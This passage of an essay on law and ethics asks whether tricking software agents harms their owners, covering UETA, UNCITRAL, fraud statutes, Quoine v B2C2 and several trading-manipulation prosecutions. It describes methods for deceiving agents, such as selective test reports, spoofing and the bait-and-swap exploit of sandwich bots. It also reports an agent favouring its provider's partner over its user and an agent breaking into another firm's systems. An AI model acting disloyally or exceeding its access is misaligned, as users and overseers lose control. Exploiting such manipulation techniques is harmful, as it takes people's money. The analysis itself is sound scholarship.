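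US law on electronic transactions reaches a similar result by treating the program as a tool. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* in 1999 as a model for state legislatures, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act calls the program an "electronic agent", but its official comments describe it as a tool of the person who uses it. If a company's computer orders goods whenever stock runs low, the orders are the company's acts. Two electronic agents can form a contract with no person reviewing it, because the necessary intention comes from how people programmed and used the machines. The drafters expected that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition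 in light of those abilities.

The Act also has a rule about errors, but it may not help Ana. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the transaction if the agent gave her no chance to correct it. According to the official comments, this covers only human errors. An agent's error falls under any security procedure the parties agreed on, or under the general law of mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the rule more broadly, so that it can also let individuals cancel transactions their agents made. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) asks whether this would mean that no purchase by an agent is final until its user has had time to check it, and describes the consequences as largely untested.

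In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Under the model law, parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions (UNCITRAL, 2025). If they don't, the law attributes an action to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. The accompanying guide lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person doesn't have to know what the system did at each step.

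An optional article would prevent a seller from relying on an action that the buyer couldn't reasonably have expected, if the seller knew or should have known that. This might help Ana if her agent paid $48,000 for a laptop. It would less clearly help if the agent paid $480, since that is roughly the purchase she sent it to make.

Attributing an action to a person doesn't settle whether that person is liable. UNCITRAL states that its rule only identifies the person behind an action and leaves the consequences to other law, so Ana might still have a defence or a claim against the seller. The statutes therefore don't prove the owner-representative view, but they do explain how a person comes to bear a loss from a program's actions, and both treat this as ordinary. In 2024, for example, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for incorrect refund advice that its customer-service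 chatbot had given a passenger.

### An agent with no traceable owner

Sometimes the people dealing with an agent can't tell whom it is acting for. *Who Owns This Agent?* explains that they see the agent's messages and actions, while the company that hosts its language model sees the text passing through the model and the customer's account. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face investigated the attack while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in one of its evaluations, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. The paper proposes planting a distinctive phrase, such as an unusual order reference, where the agent will read it, then asking the hosting company to search its logs from those few minutes for the phrase. This doesn't work for agents that run entirely on their owners' computers.

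The paper is about agents that cause harm, but someone who wanted to compensate the owner of a tricked agent would face the same difficulty. The difficulty is only practical, because an anonymous owner has lost just as much money as Ana and, unlike everyone else, probably knows which agent was his.

An agent with no owner is a harder case. Suppose a programmer abandons a trading program that pays for its own server out of its profits, and someone tricks it out of $480. On the owner-representative view, nobody has suffered a loss. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) suggests assigning owners to such programs through accession, a principle of property law that gives a new thing to the owner of something closely connected with it, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. The article describes accession as generally the most efficient rule when a program can be traced to a creator. It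 also recommends accession for an untraceable program on a server that only one person or firm uses, which would presumably make that person or firm the owner.

Under such a rule, the loss could fall on someone who had never heard of the program. The harm calculation would still work, because she would be $480 poorer than she would otherwise have been. But it would be odd to say the program represented her, since she never asked it to do anything. The law can decide who owns a program's money without making the program that person's representative.

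### When the trick helps the owner

Whether an agent's action is harmful depends on whom it is acting for. *Owner-Harm* gives the example of forwarding an email to an outside address, which could be routine for one company and a serious leak for another. Similarly, a repair shop might be happy to pay $480 for a faulty laptop that most buyers wouldn't want. In the paper's tests, a safety system caught all 176 harmful requests in a benchmark of general criminal misuse but stopped only 4 of 27 attacks that tried to turn an agent against its owner. *Owner-Harm* attributes this gap to rules tied to particular software tools. A general-purpose language model caught 63% of the criminal requests and 59% of the attacks on owners, so harm to owners may not be especially hard to detect.

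Ana could be wrong about what a faulty laptop is worth to her. Suppose she told her agent $200, forgetting that a friend would repair it for $50 and leave her with a laptop worth $600. Its real value to her is $550. If the seller tricks her agent into paying $480, she loses $280 by the value she gave her agent, but she actually gains $70.

The $70 gain is the right figure for judging whether the seller harmed her. Her agent acts on her behalf, and her instructions were only her attempt to describe what she wanted. Richens and colleagues also base harm on the user's actual preferences, which an agent may have no information about. When instructions are incomplete, agency law gives a human agent some room to do what he reasonably understands the principal to want. But it would not usually let him ignore a clear limit because he hoped the principal had made a mistake.

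Ana might still object to what the seller did, because she had decided how her agent should spend her money and the seller overrode that decision. Carroll and colleagues discuss organ-donor forms, where changing the default greatly increases registrations because people tend not to bother switching. They note that some would call this a beneficial manipulation, while others would call it harmful because it overrides people's autonomy. Calling the override in Ana's case a harm makes the word cover two different complaints. It seems clearer to say that the seller wronged her and that she profited by accident.

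### Divided loyalty

Many people will get their agents from companies with their own interests. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and pays $450 because the company running it has a deal with that seller. She gets the item within her budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer, but she has lost $25. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires him to act only for the principal's benefit. If the principal gives him $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and he finds them for $9,000, he can't keep the difference.

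A company can steer a language-model agent through the system prompt, a set of instructions it adds to the user's own. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranked a platform's instructions above a developer's and a developer's above a user's. Riedl and Desai point out that secret instructions could therefore take priority over what the user asked for. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that a provider may violate antitrust and consumer protection law if it favours its own products or makes sellers pay for a listing. An agent can also be disloyal to its user when nobody profits. It might choose the $450 seller because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause the agent came to value in training.

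In the $450 example, the company told its agent which seller to prefer but did not mislead it about the prices. If anyone has a false belief, it is the user who thinks the agent works only for her. The owner-representative view still correctly counts the $25 loss as hers.

A disloyal agent can also be tricked. Suppose the $425 seller falsely convinces the agent that its rival has sold out. The user saves $25 and the company loses its commission, so it matters which of them the agent was acting for. The factors in UNCITRAL's guide support different answers, because the company controls the agent's settings while the user is the one who wants the item. UNCITRAL leaves disputes between users and providers to other law. It seems most reasonable to treat the user as the owner, since the agent was spending her money on something for her. On that view, the seller's lie harmed the company but benefited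 the owner, and the company would have little reason to complain, because the lie made its agent more loyal to her.

### Many small losses

A trick that works on one program often works on every copy of it. Someone who uses it to take five cents from each of 200,000 owners gets $10,000, but no single owner has much reason to care, and many might never notice.

Richens and colleagues define harm for one person at a time, but losses in dollars are easy to add up across people. The total depends on whether other people's gains are subtracted. In Wang and colleagues' smaller simulated market, for example, belief learners lost 184 units to spoofing, and subtracting other traders' gains reduces the total to 165. The harm was still at least 184, because one owner's windfall doesn't compensate another.

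Small losses are a better argument for having a regulator act on behalf of all the owners than for treating the losses as harmless. If 200,000 owners lose five cents each, the manipulator has $10,000 of their money, and it would be strange to conclude that the total harm is zero because five cents makes no difference to anyone's life. That conclusion looks even less plausible when an agent trades frequently, because a loss of 40 cents on each of 1,000 trades comes to $400 a day.

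### Harm to the agent itself

When a seller tricks a human clerk into overpaying, the employer loses money, and the clerk may lose her job or feel ashamed of having helped cheat her employer. The owner-representative view therefore covers only part of the harm when the agent is human. It covers all of the harm to an agent and its owner only if the agent has no interests of its own.

Ana's agent almost certainly has no welfare. It is designed to maximise a number that represents Ana's gains, and there is little reason to think that anything goes badly for the program when the number falls. A language-model agent is a more serious candidate for having welfare. If welfare consists of pleasure and pain, the agent would have to be able to feel something. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, an agent with real desires might qualify without any feelings, and tricking it into a bad purchase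 could frustrate its desire to find a good one. Many philosophers would reject that theory of welfare, and others would deny that language models have real desires.

If the agent has moral status, the seller could harm it even when its owner makes money or when it has no owner. The harm might also include what happens to it afterwards, since an owner might delete or retrain an agent that wastes money. It is unclear whether the harm would fall on the model, the copy that made the purchase, or the persona the model had adopted, and nobody knows how to weigh such a harm against Ana's $280.

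The law currently gives no role to the possibility that the agent itself is harmed. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality". Desai and Riedl worry that treating software as a human representative could help people who want to argue that it is or will become conscious. Viewing an agent as its owner's representative doesn't have to encourage that argument, since a sealed bid at an auction also represents the bidder and has no interests of its own.

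### Harm to markets and third parties

Manipulation can also hurt people who have no connection with the agent that a seller tricked. Suppose buyers' agents learn that some sellers repeat the stress test and report only a pass. The agents then lower their estimate after a reported pass from 90% to 61%, and the most they will pay falls from $560 to about $442. An honest seller who ran the test once may lose up to $118 on the sale or decide not to sell. A calculation of Ana's loss leaves out the honest seller's loss, which may be larger than some of the buyers' losses.

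Riedl and Desai discuss bots that reserve restaurant tables and resell them. If a bot gets a table by posing as an ordinary diner to a restaurant's booking agent, the restaurant that owns the agent may end up with an empty table. But customers also lose money if they have to pay for a reservation that used to be free, and the restaurant may lose customers it had hoped to keep. Riedl and Desai argue that agents should disclose whom they represent, so that the other party can decide whether to deal with them.

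These effects are harder to measure than an owner's loss, because the comparison is with how the whole market would have developed without the manipulation. They can also be gains as well as losses. When a spoofer pushes up a share price, someone who buys at that price loses, but an unrelated seller gains. The owner-representative view allows such effects to count as additional harms, but it isn't designed to find them.

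### Wrongs that harm nobody

Some manipulation leaves everyone at least as well off as before. If Ana's agent asks how many times the seller ran the test and then declines to buy, Ana loses nothing. The attempt is still objectionable, partly because of its expected harm. The seller exposed her to a risk of losing money, as it also did in the case where the laptop turned out to be sound.

Suppose instead that a seller knows her laptop is sound but has lost the paperwork, so she forges a test report. Ana's agent relies on the report and buys the laptop for $480. Ana gains $120, as the seller knew she would. The seller had no reason to expect harm, yet many people would say that she wronged Ana. On Klenk's account of manipulation, for example, what matters is whether the seller violated an entitlement, such as an entitlement to the truth.

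Someone who takes this position has to say what Ana was entitled to, given that she got a good laptop at a price she was happy to pay. The most plausible answers are honest evidence and control over how her agent makes decisions, neither of which has a dollar value in the harm calculation.

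## Whether a machine can be deceived in fraud and contract law

Fraud law gives people a right to honest evidence, at least from those who hope to profit by misleading them. In England, though, prosecutors long had to show that the false evidence had misled a person. A seller who could be guilty of a deception offence for lying to a human clerk might not be guilty for telling the same lie to a program, because most lawyers thought that nobody could deceive something without a mind.

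### The older English rule

Under the Theft Act 1968, a false statement could amount to a deception offence only if it influenced somebody. A case note on *Regina v Lambie* quotes a 1945 judgment that refers to the inducement "acting upon the mind" of the victim. In Lambie's case, which the House of Lords decided in 1981, a customer paid by credit card after going over her limit. The bank would pay the shop regardless, so the shop assistant had little reason to consider the customer's credit. The Lords still found deception, because they inferred that the assistant would have refused the sale if she had known the customer had no right to use the card.

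If a machine accepts the card, there is no assistant to draw that inference about. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, reasoned in a 2002 report on fraud that nobody can deceive a machine because it cannot believe that anything is true or false. Someone who got goods by lying to a machine had usually committed theft anyway. But theft does not cover services, so a person who got one by typing false details into a website might have committed no offence.

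### Section 2(5) of the Fraud Act

Parliament replaced the main deception offences with the *Fraud Act 2006*. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by false representation if he:

- dishonestly makes a representation that is untrue or misleading;
- knows that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading; and
- intends to make a gain, or to cause someone else a loss or a risk of loss.

The offence doesn't require anyone to believe the representation or lose anything. The Home Office (2006) gives the example of someone who misuses a credit card in its explanatory notes to the Act, and adds that it doesn't matter whether the merchant is fooled. A court would no longer need to ask what the shop assistant in *Lambie* would have done.

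That left it unclear whether anyone could make a representation to a machine. Section 2(5) resolves this by letting courts treat a representation as made if someone submits it to a "system or device" built to receive, pass on or answer communications, even if no person takes part. The Home Office's example is a person entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The Law Commission had considered such a provision unnecessary, but the Home Office thought it would be artificial to distinguish false statements received only by software from those that enter a postal system and never reach a human reader.

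Ana's seller could be guilty under this section if the seller knew about the nine failures and dishonestly sent the single test pass to get $480. The pass was genuine, but "misleading" covers a true report that gives a false impression. It would make no difference if Ana's agent had noticed the trick and declined.

It is harder to say who made the representation. Only a person can be dishonest in the sense the section requires. A seller who tells her agent to send only passes has made the representation through her software. But if the agent learned by trial and error that sending only passes sells laptops, much as Byrd's trading program learned to spoof, perhaps nobody knew that the reports were misleading. A seller who later noticed the pattern and left the agent running would have a weaker defence, since it is enough to know that a representation might be misleading. The Act also makes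 it an offence to make or supply an article, including a computer program, designed for fraud, so someone who sold software built to send such reports could face up to ten years in prison.

The Act is weak evidence that machines can be deceived. Section 2(5) applies to a chip-and-PIN machine, and few people think such a machine has beliefs about its customers. Parliament made the question irrelevant to guilt without trying to answer it.

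### Computer fraud in Germany

Germany kept its ordinary fraud offence and added another one for computers. Under section 263 of the *German Criminal Code* (1998), a fraudster damages someone's property by causing or maintaining an error, either with false facts or by distorting or suppressing true ones. German lawyers take this to mean an error in a human mind, so the section did not cover someone who fed false data to a computer. In 1986 the legislature added section 263a, which drops the error and refers instead to the result of a data processing operation. In the English translation in Lewik's *Computer fraud, section 263a German Criminal Code*, an offender can influence that result by:

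- configuring a program incorrectly;
- using false or incomplete data;
- using data without authorisation; or
- interfering with the processing in some other unauthorised way.

The offender must also damage someone's property and intend to gain an unlawful benefit. The maximum sentence is five years.

"Incomplete data" fits a seller's disclosure of only one test result out of ten. Using a stolen password to change the agent's buying rule would probably count as incorrect configuration instead. The section therefore covers both misleading a program and overwriting it under the same offence. That makes sense if the aim is to protect Ana's money, but a conviction for computer fraud wouldn't show that anyone had manipulated her agent.

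To decide whether a use of data was "unauthorised" for the purposes of computer fraud, German courts ask whether the same conduct would have deceived a hypothetical human doing the machine's job. In 2001 the Federal Court of Justice compared a cash machine with a bank clerk who considers only what the computer checks. Under this test, a customer who uses his own card to withdraw more than he can repay does not commit computer fraud, because the machine did not check whether he could repay, though a better-informed clerk might have refused him. The court's comparison is much like the one between Ana's agent and a human clerk.

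### Kennison v Daire

In Australia, prosecutors avoided the question of deception by charging a man with larceny, which means taking property without the owner's consent. He had closed his account with a South Australian bank but kept the card, and he later used it to withdraw $200 from a cash machine. The machine was offline and could not check whether the account still existed. It paid anyone who had a card and the matching PIN.

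In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), a man argued that a bank had consented to his withdrawal by programming its cash machine to pay. The High Court of Australia rejected this argument. The bank had made the trick easier, but it had not agreed to give money to people without accounts. StudentVIP's *Criminal Law and Procedure Exam Notes* summarise the decision as holding that the machine had no authority to give the bank's consent.

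This seems to conflict with the rule that a program's acts are its owner's acts, which would bind Ana to her agent's purchases. But that rule mainly protects people who deal honestly with a program and need to rely on what it does. The man with the old card knew the bank would not have agreed.

Ana would struggle to use the same argument against the seller. According to the StudentVIP notes, the High Court held in *Ilich v R* (1987) that mistaken consent is still consent unless the mistake is fundamental, such as a mistake about who is receiving the property, what the property is or how much of it there is. Ana sent her agent to buy a laptop, and it paid the right seller the agreed price for one. A mistake about the laptop's condition is of a different sort, so fraud would be a better charge than theft.

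Mondaq's *My ATM overpays, can I keep it?* describes a High Court case from the 1980s, apparently this one, as resting on the fact that a cash machine isn't human. Because the machine has no mind, nobody can deceive it, which rules out fraud. It also can't consent, so taking the cash is theft.

New South Wales has since changed its definition of deception. Stacks Law Firm's *Was the man who made a bank withdrawal of $2 million* explains that deception there includes causing a computer or machine to make a response that the person is not authorised to cause. Prosecutors relied on this definition against a customer whose bank had mistakenly let him overdraw his account by about $2 million. The trial court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison, but an appeal court quashed his convictions in *Moore v R* (2016). Gregoire and Nedim report that the bank had charged him interest and a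 $9 fee for each of 50 overdrafts, and that the appeal judge saw nothing covert in what he did. The bank's system had an accurate record of every withdrawal. He took advantage of the bank's mistake without giving the system any false information, so it would also be odd to say that he manipulated it.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

After a trick, criminal law decides whether to punish the person who played it, and contract law decides whether the deal stands. The best-known decision on contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. On 19 April 2017, B2C2's program sold about 309 Ether for about 10 Bitcoin each, when the market price was about 0.04 Bitcoin. It received more than 3,000 Bitcoin for Ether worth roughly 12 Bitcoin.

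Nobody had planned this. It happened in four steps:

1. Quoine had its own program, which copied prices from other exchanges into its order book. Because of an oversight by Quoine, that program stopped posting new orders.
2. B2C2's program could no longer find enough orders from which to calculate a price. It switched to a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin, which its programmer had set in advance.
3. Quoine's platform calculated, from the few orders left, that two customers who had borrowed Ether no longer had enough collateral. It automatically placed orders for them to buy Ether at the best price available.
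4. The best price available was B2C2's.

Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were not binding because of unilateral mistake. As *Algorithmic Contracts* explains, this doctrine applies when one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knows it. If the other party actually knew of the mistake, the contract is void. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. In an earlier Singapore case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, an online shop had listed a S$3,854 printer at S$66. The buyers who rushed to order over a thousand knew the price was wrong, so they had no contract.

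In Quoine's case, no person knew about the trades while the programs were making them, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. It chose the programmer's. Both sides had used deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* describes such algorithms as bound by parameters that someone has set. On this view, the program did only what its programmer had arranged, so any knowledge behind the offer had to be his.

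WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* gives the resulting test. A court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of the mistake. The trial judge had considered only what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. The Court of Appeal held that what he knew later also counts, up to the moment the programs made the contract, so a programmer who learns of a problem and leaves the program running can't rely on his earlier ignorance.

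B2C2's programmer passed this test, because he had not chosen the fallback price in the belief that only a mistaken buyer would pay it. The majority also held that the two customers had made a wrong assumption about how the platform would work, not a mistake about a term of their contracts. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that the four-judge majority included the Chief Justice of Singapore and a former Chief Justice of Australia. The majority held Quoine liable for breach of contract but reversed the trial judge's finding that Quoine had also breached a trust.

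The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances, because he thought it was wrong to look for knowledge in someone who had written the program earlier and was not watching. Anyone who saw Ether selling for 250 times its market price would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

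The majority's rule makes trades more secure, because a trader's profits don't depend on how a judge later views the deal. It also gives exchanges a reason to maintain their software. But it makes obvious errors hard to correct when a program makes the deal, since the person whose knowledge counts will seldom have imagined the particular error. Mance's approach treats people who trade through programs more like people who trade in person.

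### When no programmer foresaw the deal

Suppose a seller's agent mistakenly lists a $480 laptop at $4.80 and Ana's agent, which uses a language model, buys it. Under the majority's test, a court would look for a programmer who knew that only a mistaken seller would offer that price. But nobody at the company that built Ana's agent has thought about this laptop, and Ana, who didn't program the agent, may not know about the purchase yet.

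The court limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, but whether a program is deterministic matters less than whether its programmer could foresee what it would do. Turning off the randomness in how a language model chooses words can often make it give the same answer to the same input every time. Its developers still couldn't list its answers in advance, and they didn't set a fallback price that a court could ask them about. The trial judge in Quoine's case recognised part of this problem, and expected the law on knowledge to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own.

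If courts applied the programmer test to such systems anyway, mistaken parties would almost always lose. The test would also favour firms that knew as little as possible about their agents. A test based on the owner's knowledge would work if owners watched each deal, but most people use an agent so that they don't have to.

A court could instead ask what the agent believed. Before buying the laptop, Ana's agent might have recorded that the price was almost certainly an error. That would be good evidence of an attributable belief, and it seems fair that Ana shouldn't keep a bargain that depended on it. But an agent that bought without recording anything would leave its owner better off than one that kept accurate records.

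Mance's question avoids these problems because it doesn't require anyone to have known anything. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose work Desai and Riedl cite, similarly describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions, and argue that the law should judge them by objective standards. A reasonable buyer would realise that $4.80 was a mistake, so the seller could cancel the sale. A price of $240 would be less clearly a mistake, because sellers sometimes sell things at half price. Desai and Riedl imagine a sales agent that makes this error. They also mention a real business whose owner honoured the prices his AI tools had wrongly quoted to customers.

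### False statements made to a machine

Ana has a better argument about the faulty laptop than mistake, because her seller caused the false belief, whereas B2C2 had not misled anybody. In English law, someone who makes a contract because of the other party's false statement can usually cancel it, and can claim damages if the statement was fraudulent. The traditional rule assumes that the statement influenced the person who made the contract, which raises the same problem as the old deception offences.

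An English judge dealt with that problem in *Renault UK v FleetPro Technical Services* (2007). A dealer had ordered cars through Renault's computer system using a discount code meant for members of a pilots' association, although the buyers were not members. The judge saw no objection in principle to holding that someone can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine acting for the claimant, provided that the machine would have processed the transaction differently if given the correct information.

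This is almost the same as the test for whether a seller misled Ana's agent or overwrote it, and her agent meets the condition. The decision gives more direct support than the Fraud Act to the view that a program can be the target of a false statement, because it requires the statement to affect what the program does. It doesn't require the program to have a mind. Renault's system could meet the condition by checking a code against a list.

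### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation directly. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban has four further conditions:

- the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons";
- it does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
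- it causes them to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made; and
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group of persons.

The June 2023 draft that *Strengthening the EU AI Act* quotes also referred to persons and groups of persons. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A shopping agent fits none of these descriptions, so the Act does not protect Ana's agent for its own sake.

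The Act might still protect Ana. The fourth condition allows the harm to fall on someone other than the person whose behaviour the system distorts, so she can be the one harmed. The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on financial interests, though a $280 loss may not be significant enough. The second and third conditions are a larger difficulty because they require a person who made a bad decision. Ana decided to use an agent before the seller did anything, and her agent decided to buy.

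Ana's lawyer could argue that the purchase was her decision because her agent made it for her. Contract law already treats the decision as hers when it makes her pay. But that rule determines who owes $480 and doesn't address anyone's ability to make an informed decision. A court may also hesitate to read a ban with heavy fines so broadly. The argument would be much easier if Ana had seen the test report and approved the purchase herself. The article would also apply if the seller's agent misled a human purchasing manager and the manager's employer bore the loss.

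The amendments proposed in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* would not have helped Ana, because they all deal with influence on human psychology. The paper proposed that the Act protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour, and that it replace "personality traits" with a broader category of psychological traits. It also defined deception by an AI system partly as distorting "a user's understanding, preferences, or behaviour", and Ana was not a user of the seller's agent. To cover her case, legislators could extend the second and third conditions to decisions made by a system acting for a person, much as section 2(5) of the Fraud Act extended representations to systems and devices.

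### Bringing the owner back in

Desai and Riedl rely more on engineering than on new prohibitions in their proposals for shopping agents. They point out that agents usually buy things through APIs, which let one program send requests to another. The company running an API decides which requests to accept, so a shop could reject an order for a thousand pizzas. This protects owners against some of their agents' more extreme mistakes, but it is little help when the shop is deceiving the agent.

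They also want agents to explain their actions beforehand, so that users can prevent mistakes, and afterwards, so that users can reverse them. Before paying, Ana's agent might tell her that it was relying on a single test report from the seller. She could then ask the seller how many times it had run the test. If the seller lied and she approved the purchase, the seller would have misled a person, and even the older English rule would have applied. Explanations before every purchase would make the agent less convenient, so Ana might want them only for purchases above a certain price.

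## Four prosecutions for tricking trading programs

Asking Ana to approve each purchase might work for laptops, but trading programs react in fractions of a second, so they have to act without their owners' approval. Anyone who watches one for long enough can learn how it reacts. Prosecutors in Norway and the United States have charged several people who made money by exploiting such reactions. Only one of the four cases discussed here has led to a conviction that still stands.

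### Larsen and Veiby

Timber Hill, a brokerage that specialised in automated trading, had a program on the Oslo stock exchange that offered to buy and sell certain shares all day. Its selling price was always slightly higher than its buying price, and the firm hoped to earn the difference. Norway's Supreme Court describes in *HR-2012-00919-A* (Norges Høyesterett, 2012) how two day traders who did not know each other found the same weakness in the program. It raised both prices whenever someone bought from it and lowered both whenever someone sold to it. It did this however small the trade was, and even if it still had shares on offer at the old price.

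Suppose the program starts by offering to buy at 50.00 kroner and sell at 50.50, and moves both prices by 0.20 kroner after each trade (the figures are invented).

| Trader's action | Price per share | Program then buys at | Program then sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 2,000 shares | 50.50 | 50.20 | 50.70 |
| Buys 100 | 50.70 | 50.40 | 50.90 |
| Buys 100 | 50.90 | 50.60 | 51.10 |
| Buys 100 | 51.10 | 50.80 | 51.30 |
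| Buys 100 | 51.30 | 51.00 | 51.50 |
| Sells 1,200 | 51.00 | 50.80 | 51.30 |
| Sells 1,200 | 50.80 | 50.60 | 51.10 |

The trader ends up 760 kroner ahead. He loses 40 kroner on the 400 shares he bought in small lots but makes 800 kroner on the first 2,000 shares, because his small purchases raised the price the program would pay to buy them back.

The real traders did this with three thinly traded shares, sometimes in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. They had to finish each round within a few minutes, before anyone else's order disturbed the prices, and they occasionally lost money. The judgment omits their names, but AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, a reprinted *Financial Times* report, identifies them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. Prosecutors charged one man with 42 rounds and the other with 30, between November 2007 and March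 2008. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, averaging less than 6,000 kroner a round, and they almost always traded against Timber Hill.

The charge was market manipulation. The Norwegian statute bans trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and trades that secure an artificial price. In October 2010, Oslo District Court gave the men suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 270,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecution appealed, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

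All five judges agreed that the trades fitted the statute's definition of manipulation. The small purchases looked like demand, but the traders made them only to move the program's prices. The majority acquitted the traders anyway, because Norwegian criminal law has an unwritten exception for conduct that a statute's wording covers but the legislature did not mean to punish. Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, admitted she had doubts about applying the exception.

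### Coscia

Michael Coscia, who ran a firm that traded commodity futures in the United States, used spoofing. From August to October 2011, his software placed a small order that he wanted to trade on one side of the market and much larger orders on the other. The large orders moved the price towards his small one. The software cancelled them after a fraction of a second, or sooner if the small order had traded or anyone had begun to accept the large ones. It then did the same in the opposite direction. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones.

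A jury convicted Coscia in 2015 of six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. He was the first person convicted under a 2010 law against spoofing. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the verdict in *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

Coscia argued that his large orders were genuine because anyone quick enough could have accepted them, and he would then have had to honour the trade. The court replied that he had designed the software to prevent that. The programmer who built it had testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to work as decoys. In the court's view, placing an order with the intention of cancelling it gives a false impression even though the order is briefly binding.

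Many traders each lost a little, and nobody could work out the total, so the sentencing judge used Coscia's gain of about $1.4 million as an estimate. Much of the money probably came from people who were using software. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined Coscia in 2013 for using the same method on a London exchange, found that he had profited mainly at the expense of high-frequency traders and others with automated systems.

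### Eisenberg

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency platform whose software lent money automatically. The only security for a loan was the borrower's own positions on the platform, at their current market value. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*, a law firm's summary of the court's ruling, describes what the trader Avraham Eisenberg did in October 2022:

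1. He opened two accounts. One held a bet that the price of MNGO, the platform's own token, would rise, and the other held an offsetting bet that it would fall.
2. He bought large amounts of MNGO on three other platforms, which pushed up its price. The first bet now looked very valuable, and he borrowed against it.
3. He sold MNGO on those platforms, and the price fell. The second bet gained value, and he borrowed against that too.

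The two bets cancelled out, so together they were never worth much. If each had covered 100 million tokens, a rise of 30 cents would have added $30 million to one account and taken $30 million from the other. But a trader could borrow against the winning account and abandon the losing one. Eisenberg borrowed over $100 million, nearly everything on the platform, at the expense of the users who had deposited it. Four days later he described this on Twitter as a "highly profitable trading strategy" and said it was legal.

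A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception). In May 2025 the trial judge overturned all three convictions. The judge accepted that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO, but vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the offences took place in New York, so prosecutors could still bring those charges in another district.

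The judge acquitted Eisenberg outright on the wire fraud charge. Prosecutors had argued that by offering his positions as collateral, he implied that they were valuable and that he had not manipulated their price. But the platform had no rule against manipulation, and did not require borrowers to repay their loans or maintain enough collateral. The judge held that there was too little evidence that Eisenberg had told the platform anything false. Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*, a report on a 2026 hearing in the fourth case.

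### Peraire-Bueno

Ethereum is a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. Its users add a new block of transactions about every 12 seconds, and people can see many of the transactions waiting for the next block. A "sandwich bot" looks through these for someone about to buy a token. It buys the token first, lets the other person's purchase push the price up, and then sells at a profit. This works only if the three transactions stay in that order.

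The *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), filed by lawyers for the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, describes how the bots' trades reach the ledger. A bot sends its transactions to a "builder", who assembles a block and passes it to a "relay". The relay shows a summary of the block to a "validator", the user whose turn it is to add the next block. The relay reveals the contents only after the validator has signed the summary, which is supposed to stop validators from looking inside a block and rearranging it.

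In April 2023 the brothers, who were running validators of their own, did the following:

1. They submitted eight bait transactions, each of which looked like an attractive purchase to sandwich.
2. Three traders' bots spent about $25 million on the same tokens, planning to sell them immediately after the bait purchases.
3. The brothers' validator signed a summary in which two important fields were set to zero. The relay did not check those fields, and revealed the block.
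4. The brothers replaced their bait purchases with sales of the same tokens, and so collected the money that the bots had just paid in. The bots could no longer sell, and their owners were left holding nearly worthless tokens.

*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) mentions a bot that paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25. A trade like that makes sense only if the bot can reverse it moments later. The indictment alleged that the bots had set their purchases to go through only if the bait and the resale came next. The defence pointed out that the purchases had gone through anyway and that the indictment did not explain why.

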